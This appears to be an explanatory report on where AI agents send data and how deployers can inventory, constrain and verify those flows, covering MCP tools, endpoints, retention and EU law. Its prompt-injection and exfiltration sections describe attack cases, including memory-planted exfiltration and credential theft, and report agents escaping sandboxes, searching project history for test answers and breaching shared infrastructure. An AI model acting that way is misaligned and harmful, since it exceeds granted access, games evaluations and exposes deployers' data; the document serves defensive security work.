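# Where AI agents send data and which tools they call: how deployers can constrain and verify it

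## What an AI agent sends out, and to whom

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task is complete. Besides replying to its user as a chatbot does, an agent can read a mailbox, query a database, search the web, run code and send messages. To do this, it sends the data it is working with to other organisations. In most set-ups these include the company that runs the model, and often also search services, tool suppliers, intermediaries that forward requests and log-collection services, some of them in other countries. The deployer, meaning the organisation or person who puts the agent to work and is responsible for its data, usually owns only a few of the machines that handle that data.

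### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The agent's software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a few facts about the surroundings (for Codex, the current folder and the user's command shell) and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the inference provider, the company whose computers run the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, such as fetch a page or send an e-mail. The software carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. Bolin notes that the model can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns a final message.

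The agent resends everything because the provider's server, by default, does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models works the same way. According to the company's *Using the Messages API*, developers always send the full history.

The volume grows quickly. If the opening prompt holds *b* tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and each tool result adds *d* more, *n* requests carry *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. Six requests carry 6*b* + 15*d*, and a hundred carry 100*b* + 4,950*d*. A document that enters the prompt at request *k* leaves the deployer's machine *n* − *k* + 1 times, though the agent read it once. If every request goes to the same company by the same route, the repetition adds little harm, since the company already has the document after the first request. The repetition matters more when the route changes partway,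 because the deployer switches models or an intermediary spreads requests over several providers. Each new recipient then gets the whole history, including any file the agent opened earlier for another purpose.

Providers offer ways for an agent to send less data, but these leave more of it stored with the provider. OpenAI's interface has an option that lets the server continue from a stored response. Bolin explains that Codex does not use it, partly because such storage would conflict with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a similar option, in beta, on 2 November. The agent sends only new messages, and Anthropic's server holds the conversation. The conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of last use.

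### One claim, from e-mail to reply

In a hypothetical example, a Dutch insurer uses an agent to handle small household claims. The agent reads claim e-mails, looks up customers in a database, searches the web for repair prices, runs small scripts and sends replies. A customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined an oak floor, and attaches photographs. To handle the claim, the agent makes five tool calls and sends six requests to the inference provider.

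| Tool call | Who receives the call, and what it contains | What the next request to the inference provider adds |
|---|---|---|
| None yet: the e-mail has arrived | No one | Instructions, tool definitions, the e-mail and photographs |
| Look up the customer | The insurer's own database server: a policy number | Name, address, date of birth, bank account, earlier claims |
| Search for repair prices | A search company: the query | Search results |
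| Open a price list | The website's operator: the page address | The text of the page |
| Run a script | The insurer's own computer: the script and its figures | The calculated payment |
| Send the reply | The mail services on both sides and the customer: the reply | Confirmation of sending |

The inference provider receives far more data than anyone else. All six requests contain the e-mail and five contain the customer's record, although only one step needed the address and none needed the date of birth. The search company needs no personal data, but the model writes the query, and nothing in the loop itself prevents it from including the customer's street or name.

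Where a tool runs also affects what the insurer can observe. The tool list that Bolin prints includes both a web search that OpenAI provides and a command shell on the user's own machine. If the insurer uses a search tool that the provider runs, the query goes out from the provider's computers and never crosses the insurer's network.

### Tools, plugins and intermediaries

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to applications. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, either on the user's machine or remotely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits and more than 950 MCP servers in Anthropic's own directory. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent's application the host. The host keeps the full conversation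 and opens a separate connection to each server, which receives only the context it needs.

That is a design principle, and whether it holds depends on the host and on what the model puts into each call. If the model copies a whole customer record into a field meant for a policy number, the server gets the record. A server can also receive data by requesting a response from the model while handling a call. The host passes the request to the model and returns the answer to the server.

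Anthropic points out in *How we contain Claude across products* that a deployer can read a local server's code and lock its version. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any time after the deployer approves it. A local server may still pass data to an outside service, however, because "local" only describes where the program runs. The agent's own protection may not cover a local server either. Codex's sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and MCP servers must supply their own safeguards.

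A plugin, or skill, is an installable bundle of instructions, code or tool definitions that extends an agent. Its instructions go into the prompt, so a plugin can change what the agent does with other tools even if it contains no code.

A router, or gateway, may also sit between the agent and the inference provider, where it forwards requests and can read them. Adding one can be as simple as changing a setting. Codex, for example, lets its user configure the address it sends prompts to. Some deployers run their own router. Others buy access from a reseller, and the provider may then know the deployer only as one customer within the reseller's account. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let gateway operators and resellers tell it which end customer a request is for.

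### Prompt injection

All of this happens without anyone attacking the agent. But the insurer's agent reads mail from anyone who knows the claims address, and some of that mail may contain a prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model as data but that someone wrote for the model to follow as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when it arrives in outside content such as an e-mail or web page, and direct when it comes through the user's own input.

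Programmers met a similar problem decades ago in databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would execute it. The remedy is that a database can receive the command and the user's text separately, so it never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this does not work for a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents, where the same layers of the model process trusted instructions and outside material as one sequence.

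Developers tag the parts of the sequence to mark the user's words, tool results and so on, and train models to give each part its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then put text written in a user's style inside tool-output tags, the classifiers mostly classified it as user text, which showed that the models were inferring the speaker largely from the text's style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

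Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, against 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. These large gains came after OpenAI's statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but they do not refute it. Zero successes in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and a fixed set of scenarios does not adapt as a real attacker can. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers almost always broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. Even a small success rate matters to the insurer, because an attacker can send more e-mails for free.

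David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider may trick into misusing its privileges, and using ordinary code outside the model to limit what it can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives much the same advice, on the grounds that the most effective attacks now resemble attempts to deceive employees and can be as hard to spot as a lie. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (a source) and an action that does damage in the wrong context (a sink). Some tools are therefore dangerous only in combination, such as the claims mailbox, which is a source, and the tool that sends replies, which is a sink.

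### Exfiltration and its four causes

Exfiltration is the movement of data to someone who should not have it. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, has an entry on how this happens through agents, which MITRE D3FEND reproduces as *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The agent puts sensitive information into the input of a tool that can write or send data, and the tool delivers it to an inbox, document or server the attacker controls, as part of an apparently legitimate action. The attack may use a false instruction to misuse a legitimate tool, or the tool itself may be malicious. The entry assumes an adversary, but deployers also have to deal with data going to the wrong place without one. Four causes account for most cases.

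The most familiar recipient is an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. Text in an untrusted document or web page could plant an instruction in the app's long-term memory, after which the app sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. It leaked the data by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text. The attack would have failed if the app had been allowed to contact only the servers the user's task required, or if outside text had been unable to alter a memory that should have held only the user's preferences.

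The second cause is a dishonest or compromised supplier. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers altering a harmless tool already in an agent's set-up so that it silently passes data on. Inference providers and routers are also suppliers, and their employees or intruders may be able to read prompts and logs. In these cases, data can leak even if no hidden text reaches the model and the agent does exactly what its deployer intended.

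A careless user can produce the same result. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Along with ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that the model had nothing anomalous to detect, since the instruction came from its own user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the transfer.

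Finally, an agent may overstep without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The most serious case so far is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list seven kinds of attacker, from outsiders who plant content to insiders with access to logs. Their list doesn't cover agents that overstep unprompted, because those cases involve no attacker.

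At the insurer, an injected e-mail, a prompt that a clerk copied from elsewhere or an overzealous agent could each lead to the same tool call, which sends a customer's record to a stranger. Anthropic warns that after a successful injection the log contains only an authorised call that worked. This is a reason to prefer controls that work without identifying the cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for such controls, which treat the model as untrusted and block forbidden data flows whatever triggered them. They do not stop a supplier from misusing data that the agent was permitted to send it.

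### Constraining a flow and verifying it

A deployer constrains a flow by making it impossible or by blocking it before it happens. The insurer might withhold bank account numbers from the agent, or use ordinary code to reject any reply to an address other than the claimant's. Such a control works only if every relevant action passes through it. It also enforces only the rule as written, which may not be the rule the deployer needed.

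Verifying a flow means obtaining evidence of what happened, or of what a system is set up to do. The evidence can come from logs, tests with planted data, an auditor, or attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote computer is running. Verification shows whether a constraint works as intended. Outside its own systems, a deployer often has only verification and the contract to rely on. Bolin writes that, for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not their data. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. The insurer has no access to the machines these statements describe. Its check on outgoing mail can stop a customer's record from reaching a stranger, but does not affect the five copies the inference provider has already received.

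## Listing every destination

A deployer can't block or check a data flow it doesn't know about, so it should start with an inventory of destinations. Each entry lists a destination, the data it receives, its operator, its country, its purpose, and the evidence for these details. The deployer first uses configurations and suppliers' documents to list the destinations it expects. It then runs the agent, records the traffic, and investigates every difference between the list and the recording.

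### Reading configurations and suppliers' lists

The list starts with the entries in the agent's configuration, which include the inference provider's address, the MCP servers, the plugins and any log collector. A program may read several settings files, and the deployer has to know which ones take effect. Claude Code, for instance, ignores project settings that specify where to send telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running). According to Anthropic, this prevents a downloaded project from redirecting the user's logs, although the project can still switch an export off.

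Suppliers often publish the hosts that a customer's firewall must allow. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* lists them for its Claude Desktop app when the model runs at Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Conversations go only to that provider, but by default the app also makes four other kinds of connection.

| Kind | Who receives it | What it carries | Cost of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential telemetry | Sentry, Datadog | Crash reports, error traces, timings | Staff must collect logs and send them to Anthropic for support |
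| Non-essential telemetry | Anthropic | Feature use, session counts, clicks | The app can save diagnostic reports only locally |
| Non-essential services | Anthropic, Google, content delivery networks | Requests for icons, previews, fonts and a tool directory | Generic icons, static previews |
| Updates | Anthropic | Version checks and downloads | Staff must distribute new versions |

Anthropic states that neither kind of telemetry contains prompts or responses. With all four switched off, the app needs only the inference provider and one Anthropic download host, and an offline installer removes the need for that host. Optional features can need additional hosts, such as GitHub and the Python package registry for extensions written in Python. Settings also interact, so leaving non-essential telemetry on adds an Anthropic host to the addresses the agent may reach from inside its sandbox. Anthropic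 therefore tells customers to rely on the list that the app computes from their current settings.

Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code sends usage metrics and error reports by default when the model runs at Anthropic, but usually not when it runs at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Wherever the model runs, the agent's fetch tool sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to be checked against a blocklist before it opens a web page. A deployer that runs the model at another company therefore still discloses to Anthropic which sites its agent visits. This check has its own setting, and the general switch for non-essential traffic does not stop it.

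Add-ons can also send their own telemetry. Claude-mem's *Telemetry* describes anonymous usage data that the add-on sends through the analytics company PostHog unless the user opts out.

Subprocessor lists name the companies to which a supplier passes customer data to provide its service. These transfers do not cross the deployer's own network. Superset's *Subprocessors* (2026) lists separate companies for the model, web search, error monitoring and product analytics, all in the United States. In May 2026, the automation company Zapier (2026) listed Bright Data as its supplier of web searches for customers' queries.

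The location column in a sub-processor list can be very broad. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025) gave Microsoft's location as sixteen countries and Cloudflare's as whichever data centre was closest to the user. The lists also change, and Zapier has already replaced its May version, so a deployer should keep dated copies and subscribe to change notices where the supplier offers them.

### Recording the traffic

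Without a proxy, a deployer can see little more than the IP address and port of each connection, because encryption hides the content. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending a stolen file can then look the same. A recording proxy sits between the agent and the internet. The deployer makes the agent's machine trust the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can decrypt each request, save its full web address and content, and re-encrypt it before forwarding it.

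Some programs bypass a proxy, so the set-up in *ShieldNet* (2026) also captures raw network packets and blocks UDP port 443, which apps such as Claude Desktop could use to avoid interception. MCP servers make their own connections, so deployers need to record their traffic as well as the agent's. The test environment in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) uses an interceptor to log the requests MCP servers send to outside services.

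The agent should run alone on a machine or in a container during the recording. Developers and agents both install packages, run scripts and open encrypted connections, so traffic from a shared workstation doesn't show which program caused it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes this problem at length. The test data should be fictitious, because the recording will contain everything the agent sends.

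A recording also covers only what the agent did while it ran. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to run the MCP servers in 100 code repositories automatically and completed a basic scan for 35. Their tool avoided calls that looked destructive and filled in simple arguments, and they warn that it can therefore miss behaviour that depends on a login, realistic data or several steps. The insurer needs test claims that use every tool, and at least one deliberate crash, because error reports are sent only after an error.

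### Flows that are easy to miss

Tools that run on the provider's servers are the largest gap in a local recording. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that Claude contacts a remote connector from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user is working in the desktop app. The deployer's proxy therefore records the exchange with Anthropic but not the connection to the tool. Local MCP servers in the desktop app, however, use the local network, and Claude Code communicates with MCP servers from the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. As a result, the same tool may appear in one product's recording but not another's.

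A deployer can check what requests an agent makes by giving it a web page whose visitors the deployer can log. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (Borysenko, 2026) tested nine coding agents and six chat assistants this way in February and March 2026, giving each the same prompt three times. The coding agents made one to four requests per prompt, and the assistants made one or two. The assistants' requests appeared to come from their providers' servers and usually named the product. Most of the coding agents identified themselves only as generic web software, so a site's log would not show that the requests came from an agent. The study used one simple public page, and later versions of these products may behave differently.

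An agent that uses helper models or sub-agents sends additional requests to inference providers. A sub-agent is a separate model session that handles part of the main agent's work. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) found references to sub-agents in all five coding agents they studied. They redirected each agent's provider address to a local server and captured the first request to the main model from each of 1,886 releases. OpenCode and some versions of Claude Code could first send the user's prompt to a helper model to generate a session title. If a deployer has assigned helpers or sub-agents to another provider, the list of destinations needs a separate entry for that provider.

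In the same captures, the agents' latest releases sent requests of 29,387 to 124,873 characters, of which the test prompt made up only 21. Besides the usual instructions and tool definitions, Claude Code's request included the machine's operating-system kernel version. Paixão and colleagues used an empty folder and stopped at the first main request, so they didn't measure what is sent once agents have started reading files.

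Links can cause connections that nobody planned. If an agent's reply contains a link, a mail or chat program may fetch the page to build a preview. The agent may also follow a link whose destination is hidden. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.9 percent of 6,499 advertising links returned by MCP servers concealed where they led, mostly behind a redirect on the server operator's own site. Advertising links are rare overall, returned by only 226 of the 101,363 open servers examined. The deployer should record every hop in the inventory, since the first and last addresses may belong to different companies.

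A script that needs a missing library contacts a package registry, and the package's installation script may contact other hosts. Each new hostname also triggers a lookup, which sends the name to a resolver that translates it into a numerical address. An attacker can hide data in the names themselves, and a web proxy may not record the lookups, though a packet capture can.

### Reading what the requests contain

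A list of hosts is not enough, because a host with a harmless purpose may receive sensitive content. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic of ten popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions. Nine relied on remote servers to generate their answers. One assistant, Merlin, sent the contents of web forms, including a social security number, to its own servers and users' questions to Google Analytics. These findings apply to particular versions from early 2025, but the insurer could use the same test to check a supplier's promise that telemetry contains no prompts.

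Data can also leave through a tool that makes no outside connection. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found leakage risks in 12.4 percent of them. For example, a server might include a password in an error message, which the agent then forwards to the inference provider with its next request. The study identified possible paths in code, so its figure does not measure how often secrets leaked in use. The insurer can look for such leaks only in the recorded requests to its inference provider.

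### What an address shows about its operator

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* surveys where remote tool servers run. Censys, which scans the internet, built a probe that connects to a service, completes MCP's opening exchange and lists its tools without calling them. By 28 April 2026, four days after collection began, it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 IP addresses (an update note dates the data to 24 April). By 6 May the dataset held more than 21,000. The country figures cover only the 7,697 services that anyone could reach by IP address alone, and exclude the 4,823 that required a hostname.

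| Country or territory | Services | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,057 | 2,586 |
| China | 950 | 710 |
| Germany | 720 | 592 |
| Hong Kong | 350 | 326 |
| France | 332 | 285 |
| Netherlands (tenth) | 180 | 139 |

Amazon's two networks hosted 2,801 of all 12,520 services, followed by Hetzner with 567, DigitalOcean with 435 and Microsoft with 425.

Such totals depend heavily on method. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 internet-facing servers and cites an earlier scan of 7,973. Pouryousef and colleagues collected addresses from package registries, certificate logs, directories and public configuration files. They contacted 332,130 of these addresses on 12 November 2026; 101,363 answered openly and 159,724 required credentials. The Censys figures cover open servers that one scanner found within a few days, some of which are probably tests or decoys. They exclude servers that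 require a login before listing their tools.

The country and network listed for an address are those of the machine that answers, and they may reveal little about the company behind the service. A small firm that rents a server from Amazon appears under Amazon. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that 65 of 76 reachable servers were on Cloudflare's network in June 2025, although most of the sample came from a single hosting platform. Cloudflare can run a program itself or relay requests to a machine in another country, and the address looks the same in both cases. Censys found 177 services behind one address, apparently a relay of this kind.

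Names are weak evidence too, because operators choose them. In Claude, a custom connector shows a listed service's name and branding if its address is on a matching domain. The insurer needs a contract or a published legal notice to identify the operator, and it should ask the operator where the data is processed.

### The insurer's inventory

Suppose the insurer runs its claims agent in Claude Code with default telemetry settings, Anthropic hosts the model, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers. By default, Anthropic may route customers' traffic to countries in several regions, and it stores data in the United States. After the agent processes fictitious claims for a day, the inventory might look like this.

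| Destination | Data sent | Operator | Country | Purpose | How confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | E-mail, photographs, customer record, tool results | Anthropic | US, Europe, Asia or Australia; storage in US | Run the model | Configuration, recording, Anthropic's statement on location |
| Blocklist check | Hostname of each site before a fetch | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Block unsafe sites | Documentation, recording |
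| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability, usage patterns | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Improve the product | Documentation, recording |
| Error reports | Details of faults | Sentry | Unconfirmed | Find faults | Documentation, recording of a deliberate crash |
| Web search | Search query | Not yet identified | Unconfirmed | Find repair prices | Query in recorded response; onward connection not visible |
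| Price-list site | Page address, insurer's network address | Building supplier, through Cloudflare | Unconfirmed | Read prices | Recording, site's legal notice |
| Package registry | Package name, insurer's network address | Python Software Foundation | Unconfirmed | Fetch a library for a script | Recording only |
| Name resolver | Hostnames | Insurer's network supplier | Netherlands | Find addresses | Packet capture, contract |
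| Customer database | Policy number | Insurer | Netherlands | Look up customer | Configuration, database log |
| Mail services | Reply to customer | Insurer's mail supplier, then the customer's | Netherlands, then varies | Send reply | Mail log, contract |

The package registry appeared only in the recording. If the insurer installs the library in advance, the agent no longer needs that connection. The insurer can also switch off usage metrics and error reports, then record again to confirm that those connections have stopped. It still needs an answer from Anthropic about the search entry, and it needs to confirm the remaining countries because location affects which laws apply.

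Each entry should include a date and a software version. Paixão and colleagues compared 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the instructions or tool definitions the agent sent changed in 29 percent of them. Most updates will not change the list of destinations, but the insurer can only find out which ones do by repeating the recording when it updates the agent, adds a tool or receives notice of a new subprocessor.

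## Choosing where the model runs and whose law applies

A single entry in the inventory's country column may not be enough, because a provider may store data in one country, run the model in another, be legally based in a third, and use support staff or subprocessors in a fourth. Copies remain in the storage location after a request is complete. Machines in the place of inference, where the model runs, handle the readable prompt. The provider's home country affects which governments can order it to hand over data, and anyone with remote access can read data from the country they work in.

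In July 2026, European customers could reach Anthropic's Claude models at an address in Sweden through Microsoft Foundry, the model service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that the model could run anywhere in the world, because Microsoft offered it there only as a global deployment. Anthropic operated the inference on Microsoft's machines, so customers also had to consider a second US company. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason.

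The location of staff can matter just as much. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China could remotely read European users' data that TikTok stored elsewhere. TikTok had not shown that the data was protected to a level equivalent to the EU's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that Microsoft is starting to have EU partners oversee its engineers' access, which is one response to this kind of concern.

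### Regional, multi-region and global endpoints

An endpoint is the address an agent sends its requests to. A regional endpoint keeps inference in one region or country. A multi-region endpoint routes requests within a larger area, such as the EU, and a global endpoint may send them wherever there is capacity. Global endpoints usually cost less, and Microsoft says they receive new models first on Azure.

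The providers use similar terms, but the choices they offer differ. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes separate settings for inference and storage, neither of which has a European option. OpenAI offers ten regions but runs models in only three of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* covers both Google's own models and other developers' models. Directions on Microsoft (2024) gives Azure prices from December 2024, which may have changed.

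| Provider | Where a customer can keep inference | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own interface | United States, or no restriction; storage only in the United States | US-only costs 10% more on recent models |
| OpenAI | United States, Europe or United Arab Emirates; seven other regions offer storage only | Residency costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026 |
| AWS Bedrock | One region, a geography such as the EU, or no restriction | Global costs about 10% less |
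| Google Cloud | A region or country, the EU or US, or no restriction; varies by model | Global is cheapest for Claude |
| Microsoft Azure | One region, the EU or US data zone, or no restriction; varies by model | In 2024, a data zone cost 10% more than global |

OpenAI's storage-only regions include the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. If a British customer selects the UK, OpenAI stores its data there but may process its prompts elsewhere. A provider's nationality doesn't guarantee where it processes data either. According to Mistral's *Regional inference*, the French company sells processing within the EU as an option, at 10 percent above its list price.

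Anthropic's own interface has no European setting, so a deployer that wants Claude to run in the EU has to use another company's cloud. Google Cloud offers Claude at an EU multi-region endpoint, and Bedrock has geographic routing for the EU.

A deployer should also prevent its developers from choosing a global endpoint by accident. Azure customers can write a policy that blocks global deployments, and Anthropic's customers can restrict a workspace to approved locations. Anthropic's responses include the location where inference ran, and Amazon's logs record the region that processed each request. These records help catch a wrong setting, but they come from the provider, so they are not independent proof that it kept its promise.

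### What the regional promise leaves out

OpenAI's regional commitment covers customer content but not "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. It also excludes the schema for structured output, the template that specifies which fields the model's answer must contain. A deployer should therefore keep customer details out of these schemas and support tickets.

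Tools are a larger exception. OpenAI states that data sent to remote MCP servers is subject to those servers' own rules on retention and location. Anthropic warns that its US-only setting does not affect where a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive processes data. A deployer that runs the tools itself may still have data stored by the provider. With Anthropic's managed agents, a customer can keep tool execution and files on its own machines, but Anthropic still stores the contents of any attached memory store, which holds what the agent should remember between sessions.

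A company can also make different commitments for different products. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that a customer's chosen region covers stored prompts and responses but not inference. Safety and abuse-monitoring data stays in the United States even if the customer chooses a region elsewhere.

Deployers also need to check whether a regional endpoint processes data in the place it is named for. Google processes requests to a European endpoint in the endpoint's own country for some models, and anywhere in its EU multi-region for others. In May 2026, Google Cloud did not guarantee the processing location for regional endpoints missing from its tables, such as those in the Middle East. According to Microsoft's June documentation, a standard regional deployment processed data in the chosen region. A later version, which TIMEWELL quotes, allows processing to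 move between regions of the same geography for operational purposes.

### Anthropic's models and Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The exceptions to such a commitment can change within a year, as they did for Claude in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work.

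On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor for Copilot. Microsoft excluded Anthropic's models from the EU Data Boundary and left them off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK. The same day, it added them to its public log of exceptions, which customers can subscribe to.

In the spring, Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in its office apps. A notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* gave 4 May as the start date. According to Microsoft, the setting was on by default for European and British customer accounts created after 25 March, and processing took place outside the boundary. Administrators of older accounts had to look up their default. Those who had left the general Anthropic setting off therefore still had to check the one for office apps.

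In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) announced on 5 November that Microsoft would process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary by the end of the year. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn Claude on by default for these customers on 9 December, unless an administrator has explicitly disabled it. The move may therefore not be complete when the default changes.

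British customers get the same default on the same day, but with less protection. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that the UK is outside the boundary and that Anthropic processes the data in the United States.

Microsoft respects a setting that an administrator has deliberately switched off, but applies the new default to one that no one has changed. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have their own setting, which stays off unless a customer turns it on. Anthropic then stores the data, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover it.

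### How long providers keep prompts

Many providers keep copies of prompts and responses to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which excludes their content from the logs and turns off the storage of responses. To choose a region outside the United States, a customer must first be approved for zero data retention or another abuse-monitoring arrangement.

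Zero retention has exceptions that matter to agents:

- OpenAI's interfaces for hosted agents, saved conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections keep content until the customer deletes it, even when zero retention is on.
- A cache may hold an encrypted, processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours.
- If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. A false alarm about a photograph in a claim e-mail would have the same effect.
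- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models and made zero retention unavailable on every platform that offered them. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from this requirement in September after businesses objected. It announced a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would eventually give customers the privacy protections of zero retention. The 30-day rule is still the default for Fable 5.2.

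Anthropic also applies these rules when Fable runs on other companies' clouds, so a deployer cannot avoid them by moving to an EU endpoint at Amazon or Google. The deployer needs either an authorised exception or a model that the rules do not cover.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered business customers that used OpenAI's API, except those with zero retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June.

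OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In January 2026, in a separate dispute in the same litigation, the district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

OpenAI's 30-day limit had always allowed for longer retention if the law required it, so complying with the order did not breach the company's terms. Customers who had read the limit as a guarantee of deletion were wrong. Zero retention protected the customers who had it because OpenAI had no logs of their content to preserve. This gives the insurer a strong reason to prefer a feature that stores nothing over one that deletes data later.

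### Transfers under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer includes giving a separate company in such a country remote access to data stored in Europe. The deployer needs one of three legal grounds:

1. The European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately.
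2. The parties have adopted safeguards, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and have assessed whether the destination's laws would undermine them.
3. A narrow exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These exceptions suit occasional transfers better than an agent that runs all day.

Since July 2023, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework has provided an adequacy finding for US companies that certify their compliance. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. That court struck down both earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A deployer should check that its provider is certified and also include standard contractual clauses in the contract, in case the framework is invalidated.

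An EU endpoint reduces these transfers but may not remove them. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, hiring an EU processor with a foreign parent company is not in itself a transfer. The customer must still consider whether foreign law could compel the processor to disclose data, because that disclosure would be a transfer. A foreign court's order alone does not justify such a transfer under Article 48 of the GDPR.

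### Access by the US and Chinese governments

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data within their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. The authorities still need the appropriate warrant, subpoena or court order. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies compel providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the US. Congress renews Section 702 for limited periods. The 2024 renewal, which ran to April 2026, also widened the range of companies covered.

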